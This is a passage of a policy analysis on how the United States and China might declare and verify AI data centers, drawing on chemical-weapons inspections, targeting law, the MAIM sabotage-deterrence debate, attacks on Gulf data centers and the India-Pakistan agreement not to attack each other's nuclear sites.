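American agencies have bought commercial cloud computing for more than a decade, and public announcements document much of it. In 2013, the Central Intelligence Agency hired Amazon to build a cloud for the intelligence agencies, in a deal that news reports valued at $600 million. Amazon opened a cloud region (a group of data centers run together) for top secret work in 2014, one for secret work in 2017 and a second for top secret work in 2021. Microsoft also has regions for secret and top secret work. In December 2022, the Department of Defense awarded contracts with a combined ceiling of $9 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for work at every level from unclassified to top secret.

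In November 2025, Amazon announced plans to add nearly 1.3 GW of computing capacity for government customers. The capacity would go to its classified regions and to GovCloud, which serves both agencies and private companies with sensitive but unclassified work. If Amazon builds all of it, the total will be about as large as Colossus 2. But the plan covers several regions, so a rival couldn't tell from it which buildings to count, and some of the users will be civilian.

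AI laboratories also have defense customers. In June and July 2025, the Department of Defense announced agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each. In early 2026, the department broke with Anthropic in a dispute over limits on military use, and OpenAI agreed to provide its models for classified networks.

These contracts are good evidence that the military is a customer, but they rarely show where its computing takes place or how much it uses. The amount could be small. If the department spent all of a $200 million agreement on renting H100 chips at an assumed $2 an hour, it would get 100 million chip-hours, enough to run about 11,400 chips for a year. At Stargate Abilene's estimated ratio of computing to power, that would take about 9 MW, or 1 percent of the campus's planned IT power. The real figure would be lower, because the agreements also pay for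 staff and software.

### Chinese procurement and inference

Hanso names some civilian government uses of China's national computing hubs. The city government of Qingyang uses a DeepSeek model for public services, and a system in Changsha uses hub computing to monitor the hygiene of rice noodle street vendors.

The evidence of military use is less direct. Procurement records show that the People's Liberation Army buys AI for intelligence analysis and information warfare, and that Chinese companies have adopted DeepSeek's technology for military work. About 1.9 percent of the army's public contracts in 2020 concerned AI or autonomy. Hanso cites no record that places this work in a particular data center.

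Hanso nevertheless considers it "highly likely" that the hubs have both civilian and military uses, because at least six of the 25 companies investing in them have military ties. The six include Huawei and the three state telecom operators, and the evidence for their ties is a US Department of Defense list of Chinese military companies. By the same reasoning, every Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle data center would be a military site, since all four companies have defense contracts. Hanso's analysis also states in a highlighted sentence that the hubs already enable battlefield operations, but the text beside it shows only that this is possible.

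Hanso's conclusion may still be right, since China has a policy of fusing military and civilian development. But a rival can't use that conclusion to tell which buildings at Horinger, if any, have a military user.

### Three possible rules

Suppose a country has ten AI data centers with 100 MW of IT power each. One serves only the military. Three commercial sites each have 20 MW reserved for government agencies, and the other six have no government users. The table shows what each rule would put on the list.

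| Rule | What the list would show | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Declare only military sites | One site, 100 MW | The location and rough size of that site |
| Declare shares of use | Ten sites, with 160 MW for government users | The rough size of each site, and the existence of some contracts |
| Declare every site above a given size | Ten sites, 1,000 MW | The location and rough size of each site |

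The first rule would give a government a reason to move its work into commercial buildings. If the army in this example closed its own data center and rented 100 MW from the other nine, the list would be empty, even though the army would have as much computing as before. A rival that found one of the nine could confirm that it was a data center, but not that it belonged on a list of military sites.

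States would also have to agree on what counts as military. The Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, the state organization with 37 data centers in Xinjiang, runs farms and companies but also has a militia. Hanso reports that the Corps oversees a 2.3 billion yuan data center project in Shuanghe, with a planned capacity of 5,000 PFLOPS, or about 5,000 H100e if the figure is for 16-bit operations. China and the United States could plausibly disagree over whether to accept a Chinese declaration that this site is civilian.

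Declaring shares of use would answer a rival's question more directly, but a share depends on how the parties measure it. Suppose an agency rents 60 MW of a 100 MW site for one week a year. Its share is 60 percent that week and about 1.2 percent over the year. If it reserves 20 MW all year and uses half of it, its share could be 20 percent by capacity reserved or 10 percent by capacity used. If an agency buys software from a supplier that chooses the cloud provider, the true share may be unknown to both the agency and the data center's operator.

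Procurement notices could occasionally expose a false declaration, for example if a state declared no government use at a site that an agency had named in a contract. They would seldom show that government use declared as 5 percent was actually 25 percent. American notices are also easier to find than Chinese ones, so this check would again favor China.

The third rule is the easiest to check from outside, because satellite images and electricity records provide evidence of a site's size. It also covers computing that a government could take over in an emergency. The US Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put defense orders first, and China's National Defense Mobilization Law lets the state requisition civilian resources. In the example, the government uses 160 MW in ordinary times but could conceivably claim much of the 1,000 MW in a war. A rival's planners would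 want both figures, but only the larger is reasonably easy to check.

A rule that requires states to declare every data center above a certain size has to include sites that serve only the military. If it exempted them, as the European Union's energy reporting scheme does, a state could remove a building from the list by calling it a defense facility. Governments might be more willing to accept the rule if each entry gave the site's location and capacity without naming the agency using it. Small classified data centers would still fall below the threshold, and the list would not show which of the large sites the military used.

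### How chemical companies declare their plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention also had to deal with mixed civilian and military uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes but can also be turned into mustard gas. The convention requires states to declare private plants according to the type and yearly quantity of chemical they handle, so a plant's obligations don't depend on whether it supplies an army.

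The Chemical Weapons Convention groups chemicals of concern into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals such as sarin that have few peaceful uses. A state may hold no more than one tonne of these in total, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The rules for other chemicals set one threshold for declaring a site and usually a higher one for inspecting it.

| Chemicals | Declaration threshold per year | Inspection threshold per year | Notice and length of inspection |
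|---|---|---|---|
| BZ, an incapacitating agent in Schedule 2 | 1 kg | 10 kg | 48 hours' notice, up to 96 hours |
| Other toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 | 100 kg | 1 tonne | Same |
| Schedule 2 precursors, such as thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | Same |
| Schedule 3, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours' notice, up to 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in all, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | Same as Schedule 3 |

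The last row is the closest to a size rule for data centers. These plants make ordinary products, but the UK government (2016) says in its guidance to companies that their "versatile production capabilities" make them relevant. A large AI data center would go on a list for the same reason. States could also copy the double threshold, perhaps by declaring every site above 10 MW but allowing visits only to those above 100 MW.

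The convention also limits how much other states learn. Companies report their production of Schedule 3 chemicals in broad ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the OPCW receives exact quantities, but the list it sends to other members on request includes only details such as each plant's name, address, chemicals and main activities, according to the rules reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. An exchange between the United States and China would have no such intermediary, so each government would have to give any sensitive figure directly to its rival or leave it out.

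Governments report their programs for protection against chemical weapons separately from their declarations of past activities. The UK, for example, submitted information about its 2024 program on April 4, 2025, about two weeks after its declaration of past activities. States could similarly describe their military use of AI computing in general terms, without stating what percentage of the computing in each commercial building is military.

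### How often inspectors visit

The system is large enough to be a serious precedent. By the end of 2024, 88 states had declared facilities or activities for 2023, 68 of them by the deadline (OPCW, 2025). The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) reports that the OPCW met its target of 200 industry inspections in 2024 and carried out its 500th in China. Both China and the United States already accept foreign inspectors in industrial plants.

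A budget decision by the OPCW (2025) provides for 210 industry inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027. India (2025) had urged the organization to return to 241, the normal number before the pandemic. The 2026 verification budget is €33.2 million, or about €158,000 per industry inspection, but the true cost is lower because the budget also pays for other verification work.

A plant can receive at most two routine inspections a year under the rules for each of Schedule 2, Schedule 3 and other organic chemicals. For Schedule 3 and other organic chemicals combined, a country can receive at most 20 inspections a year, or three plus 5 percent of its declared sites if that is lower. A country with 1,000 such sites would receive at most 20 a year, or one per site every 50 years on average. There are far fewer large AI data centers. A similar organization carrying out 210 inspections a year could visit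 each of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database twice.

### Managed access

Under managed access, inspectors and the host negotiate what the inspectors may see, so that the host can protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets the rules for challenge inspections and applies them to some routine inspections. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict laboratory tests to checking whether a listed chemical is present. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has hidden is irrelevant to the inspectors' concern, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting them look into a room from the doorway.

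The host may also ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of visiting all of them. This could work for checking hardware in a data center. Suppose a site has 20 halls, four of which contain far more chips than the state declared. If inspectors chose five halls at random, they would have a 72 percent chance of entering at least one of the four. They could count racks from the aisle without logging in to anything or learning who the customers were.

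Managed access works less well for checking what a data center is used for. Covering the computer screens in a chemical plant hides little that inspectors need, because the computers are incidental. Inspectors visit a data center to see the computers themselves, and if the host logged those computers off, the visit would reveal almost nothing about the work they had been doing.

### A plant converts more slowly than a server

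Chemical inspectors have to consider how easily a plant could switch to making or storing toxic chemicals. Workers may first have to clean the reactors, change the pipes and install protective equipment, which can take days or weeks. States must declare any additional Schedule 2 or 3 activity at least five days before it begins. An operator can reassign a server in minutes, so a five-day rule for data centers would either delay ordinary business or produce a very large number of notices.

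The 48 hours' notice before a Schedule 2 inspection would also give an operator plenty of time to move a job elsewhere. A challenge inspection allows even more time, because the host has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. Inspectors may watch the gates and search departing vehicles in the meantime, but an operator can still transfer a computing job to another site over a fiber cable.

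Inspectors can also find traces of a chemical process in samples days later, whereas a finished computing job leaves no residue on the chip and the operator controls most of the logs. Two inspections a year of 96 hours each would cover only 2.2 percent of the year, and without reliable records the inspectors would know little about the rest.

The convention's methods are more useful for checking capacity. Removing 10,000 chips in racks of 72 would mean moving about 139 heavy, liquid-cooled racks, which would be difficult to do unnoticed in 48 hours. Inspectors could therefore check a site's declared size much as they check a chemical plant's equipment, but checking a declared share of government use would need something closer to continuous monitoring.

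### What power use could reveal

Electricity meters could provide some of that monitoring. During conventional training, power use may rise and fall every few seconds as the chips pause to exchange results. The power use of a public service tends to follow its users' activity through the day. These patterns don't always hold, and an operator can obscure them with batteries or by running useless calculations during the pauses. Operators already have an innocent reason to smooth out such swings, which strain the grid.

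Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to classify a chip's work from its power use if a well-resourced state were trying to deceive inspectors. It might become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because they could record the power patterns of known jobs and compare later readings with them. The host would have to allow this access, which would be much more intrusive than a satellite photograph.

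Meters may be more useful for compute accounting, in which an operator records every job and inspectors check whether the total matches the work the chips could have done. A hall with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the records cover 6.9 million, the missing 300,000 equal about 417 chips running all month. Meter readings could help show whether chips were idle for those hours. Inspectors could also check that the records are genuine by rerunning a sample of the jobs in a data center that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues include a version of this among their main approaches but note that it has unsolved technical problems and would probably need new sensors and separate trusted computers.

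Even perfect accounting of a site's computing would not identify the user. An army and a shipping company might both train a model to recognize ships in satellite images, and the two jobs could have identical power readings and similar-looking code and data. Inspectors would therefore need the customer's name from the operator's records, which the host government could ask the operator to change.

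Scher and Thiergart favor limiting what the chips can do, whoever uses them. An operator could connect chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group but very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still answer users' questions, because text takes little bandwidth, but it couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to check the links, but they wouldn't need to see the code. States could use this to make a hall reserved for government use less worrying to others without revealing the work done there, but it wouldn't stop the military from using a finished model in the hall.

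### Objections from companies and their customers

Cloud companies would probably object most to declaring the government's share of each site's use. These figures would show how much they sell to the government, which defense contracts may forbid them to reveal. Civilian customers might also avoid a building that their government had labeled as partly military, partly because the label could make it a target in a war. States could instead declare government use in broad ranges, such as below 10 percent, 10 to 50 percent or above 50 percent, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for Schedule 3 chemicals. This would protect most of the commercial information, but a rival state still couldn't check the range from outside.

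Sensors and inspections carry a different risk. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without proper limits could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. Unlike a chemical factory, a valuable model might be copied and taken by someone who tampered with a device that reads the traffic between chips. They therefore want both sides to examine such devices before installation, and want the analysis of the readings to keep models, data and code confidential.

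Chemical companies had similar fears about their trade secrets. Some took part in trial inspections before governments finished the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the main American trade association later supported ratification. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programs for AI verification, including voluntary commitments by companies. A first trial could take place at a commercial data center with no government customers. Inspectors would count the racks in a few randomly chosen halls while the operator's engineers watched for any confidential information the inspectors could learn.

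## What would states risk by revealing their sites?

Companies worry that a list of AI data centers would help their competitors. A government that received the list could also use it to choose targets to attack, because each entry would give the location, boundary and size of a valuable facility that its owner can't move. Epoch AI estimates that a large AI data center typically costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. The Iran war, which began in February 2026, made the concern about targeting much harder to dismiss.

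### Attacks on data centers in the Gulf

Iran answered American and Israeli air strikes by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. Amazon said on March 2 that two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were "directly struck" (Chan, 2026). A drone that landed near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that the Bahrain attack was deliberate and linked such centers to the enemy's military and intelligence work (Fortune, 2026). The US military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, but Fortune could not establish whether the attacks affected any of it.

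The evidence for later attacks is more mixed. The Financial Times, citing one unnamed person, reported further damage in Bahrain in early April, according to Pattanaik (2026) in *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack but didn't name the company. Iran also claimed to have attacked an Oracle data center in Dubai. Dubai's media office called this "fake news", then said a day later that the authorities had responded to an incident, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed that cruise missiles had "destroyed" Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. Euronews (2026) had no response from Amazon, Bahrain or the United States.

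The lasting damage is better documented. In September, Amazon still could not restore access to its Bahrain facility or to one of its three zones in the UAE. It said the damage exceeded what its backup arrangements could withstand (Hindustan Times, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility*). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some customers lost their data permanently.

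Iran also threatened a large AI site, which it evidently found without a declaration. eWeek's *Iran Threatens 'Annihilation' of OpenAI’s $30B Stargate Data Center in Abu Dhabi* (2026) describes a video, published on April 3, in which the Revolutionary Guards threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, the cluster that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi, if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants. The video included a map of the site. The location was not publicly known, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the cluster is near Al Dhafra Air Base, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

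Reuters' sources also said the UAE will probably spread the rest of its planned 5 GW campus across several locations, with some buildings underground and the most sensitive military data perhaps inside mountains. G42 said work was going ahead as planned. Spreading out the campus and putting parts of it underground would make outside checks harder, as would the backup cooling that the UAE may add.

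### When the law allows an attack

The main rules on what may be attacked in war are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. China is a party to it but the United States and Iran are not, though the International Committee of the Red Cross considers the basic rules binding on every state.

A building is a lawful target only if it meets two conditions. Its nature, location, purpose or use must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A commercial data center that helps an army direct its drones would probably meet both. One that only stores the army's payroll records probably would not, nor would one that a government might conceivably requisition later. The United States interprets the first condition more broadly than many countries do, to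 cover some economic activity that sustains a war.

If the military use of a shared building meets both conditions, most military lawyers would treat the whole building as a target, even if nearly all its customers are civilians. The attacker must still take feasible precautions, such as hitting only the relevant building on a campus. It must also call off an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers disagree about how to count lost services and data. The March attacks interrupted banking, payments and delivery apps, and losing a hospital's records could harm patients far from the building.

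Fars said the Bahrain attack was meant to identify data centers' role in supporting the enemy. Taken literally, this reverses the order the law requires, because an attacker needs good reason to consider a building a military target before striking it.

If declarations listed the type of user at each site, naming a military user would give an attacker part of a legal case for striking that site. A civilian label might offer some protection if the attacker believed it. Governments would therefore have a reason to label military sites as civilian, and outsiders could rarely prove the label false.

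### Sabotage as deterrence

These rules govern conduct in war. In peacetime, the UN Charter generally forbids states to use force against each other, but some strategists think the threat of sabotage could make AI development safer. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that they model it on nuclear deterrence.

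Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state far ahead in AI could dominate the others, so its rivals would act before that happened. The rivals could covertly degrade its training runs, openly attack its computers over the internet or, as a last resort, bomb its data centers. If every state expected this response, none would try to dominate. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and his coauthors recommend warning clearly how a conflict would escalate, building data centers far from cities, and being transparent about them.

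Critics doubt that the threat would work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the proposed red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor, that sabotage might not stop a project, and that deterrence would be volatile because the stakes and uncertainty are enormous. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the proposal assumes.

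Better security could increase the risk of war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers protected their projects well against cyberattacks and other sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat. Firing one at a nuclear-armed rival's data center would risk nuclear war. The paper also predicts that better algorithms, better hardware and distributed training will eventually make large data centers unnecessary, which would leave a rival with no obvious building to threaten.

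Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the critics in AI Frontiers, counters that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage can be a proportionate defense against it. This reply is persuasive only if governments can tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary large AI project.

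From a list of data centers, a government would learn where it could strike a rival, but not whether the rival was training anything that justified a strike. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, a state would still have a reason to disclose some sites, because the list might calm a government that had imagined a much larger program than really existed. But a state that took the threat of sabotage seriously would also want to leave some sites out, so that it had spare capacity its rivals didn't know about and could continue a project after an attack.

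### How much would an attacker learn?

Attackers can already find many of the sites. On August 4, 2026, Epoch AI's open directory covered 75 data centers in North America, Europe and Asia. Declaring the coordinates of these sites would tell attackers almost nothing new. The United States and China also have reconnaissance satellites and would presumably have located each other's largest sites before any exchange of declarations.

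A state would risk more by declaring the coordinates of sites that nobody has published. Epoch AI's database covers less than half of the world's AI computing, and Chan notes that Amazon doesn't usually disclose how many data centers it operates. Secrecy might protect a 15 MW hall in an industrial district, though it did not protect Stargate UAE, a gigawatt project in open desert. A low reporting threshold would therefore expose more sites that an attacker could not easily find otherwise.

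The other fields differ a good deal in what they would add.

| Field | What an attacker might gain | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates and boundary | Little for known sites, more for small or obscure ones | A higher threshold for individual entries |
| Building diagram | Which buildings hold AI chips | Outlines and general labels, without interiors |
| Power and cooling | Which equipment the site can't run without | Total capacity only |
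| Links to other sites | Which sites depend on each other | Whether a link exists, without its route |
| Computing capacity | Which sites matter most | Broad ranges |
| Class of user | A reason to attack | One national total for government use |
| Next expected event | When expensive chips will arrive | Notice after the event |

Some safer versions of the list would be harder to check. A rival could use the number of spare cooling towers to estimate capacity, but an attacker could also use it to work out how much equipment the site can lose and keep running. Labeling a covered substation would likewise help both the rival and the attacker. States could leave such details out of the list and supply them only in answer to a specific question. Coordinates have no good substitute, since every outside check depends on them.

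Sharing the list of sites only with governments in the agreement would keep it from terrorists and from other states, unless it leaked. States might still fear that a government receiving the list would attack the sites.

### The promise between India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan agreed to list their nuclear installations for each other and not to attack them. Prime Ministers Rajiv Gandhi and Benazir Bhutto signed the agreement on December 31, 1988, and it took effect in January 1991. Each country promises not to carry out, encourage or take part in any action aimed at destroying or damaging the other's nuclear installations. The agreement covers reactors, fuel plants, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and places that store significant amounts of radioactive material.

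Every January 1, each government gives the other the latitude and longitude of its installations. The agreement doesn't require site diagrams or quantities of material, and it provides for no inspections. The promise not to attack covers every installation that fits the definition, but an attacker could more plausibly claim ignorance of an unlisted one, so each country has some reason to list its sites. A cap would instead give it a reason to omit them.

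India and Pakistan made their first exchange in 1992 and their thirty-fifth on January 1, 2026. The exchanges continued through the Kargil war of 1999, the military standoff of 2001 and 2002, and the air strikes of 2019. The latest came less than eight months after the fighting of May 2025, while India was still refusing to carry out a river-sharing treaty. During that fighting, rumors spread that India had hit Kirana Hills, a place long associated with Pakistan's nuclear program. India's air force denied hitting it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no release of radiation from any Pakistani nuclear facility.

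The record is impressive for such a simple arrangement, but the lists may be incomplete. After the first exchange, reports suggested that each country had left out a uranium enrichment plant. Neither government publishes its list, so outsiders can't check.

It's also unclear how much the promise restrained either country. Bombing a reactor could spread radioactive material across the border, and both countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Destroying a data center would cause no fallout, so an attacker would have less reason to hold back.

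The United States and China could make a similar promise about declared data centers. If it covered only civilian sites, they would argue about which ones qualified. If it covered every declared site, an army could use it to protect its computing, and its opponent would be reluctant to honor it in a war. The two governments would also have to decide whether the promise ruled out cyberattacks. If it did, it would forbid nearly all the sabotage on which MAIM depends, so a government could not sincerely make the promise while threatening such sabotage.

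### Commercial secrecy and unequal exposure

Companies might cite the Gulf attacks as a reason to keep their sites confidential. Some of that concern would be genuine, but they could also use it to hide information from competitors. A reasonable test, drawn from the table, is how much a particular field in a declaration would add to public records and satellite images. A site's total power would usually add little if its substations and chillers are outdoors. Customer names and details of spare equipment could add more.

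The security risks would also be unequal. China, which publishes less about its sites, would reveal more and might ask for something in return, such as a promise not to attack them. Smaller hosts such as the UAE could face the greatest danger, because a list might draw attention to foreign-owned sites they can't easily defend.

### The US-China dialogue since September

The United States and China now have a forum where they could raise these questions. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported its creation after the September summit. The official texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) provide for talks on risks and benefits, another exchange by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The United States calls the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, while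 China calls it AI.

Public results since then have been modest. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides were setting up the incident channel and expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump also spoke of minimal safeguards but said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports promises of more AI cooperation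 but no major breakthrough.

None of these public accounts mentions declaring or monitoring data centers, though the subject may have come up in private. They also don't confirm that the dialogue held a separate formal round in November.

The incident channel still needs work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy analyst Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He expects the channel's durability to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the dialogue could serve as a confidence-building measure, but that the relationship may not support much more than September's limited results.

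Even a narrow communication channel between governments could be useful if a fire shut down a large data center during a crisis. If the host suspected sabotage, the other government could quickly deny involvement and share what it knew, though the host would still have to decide whether to believe it.
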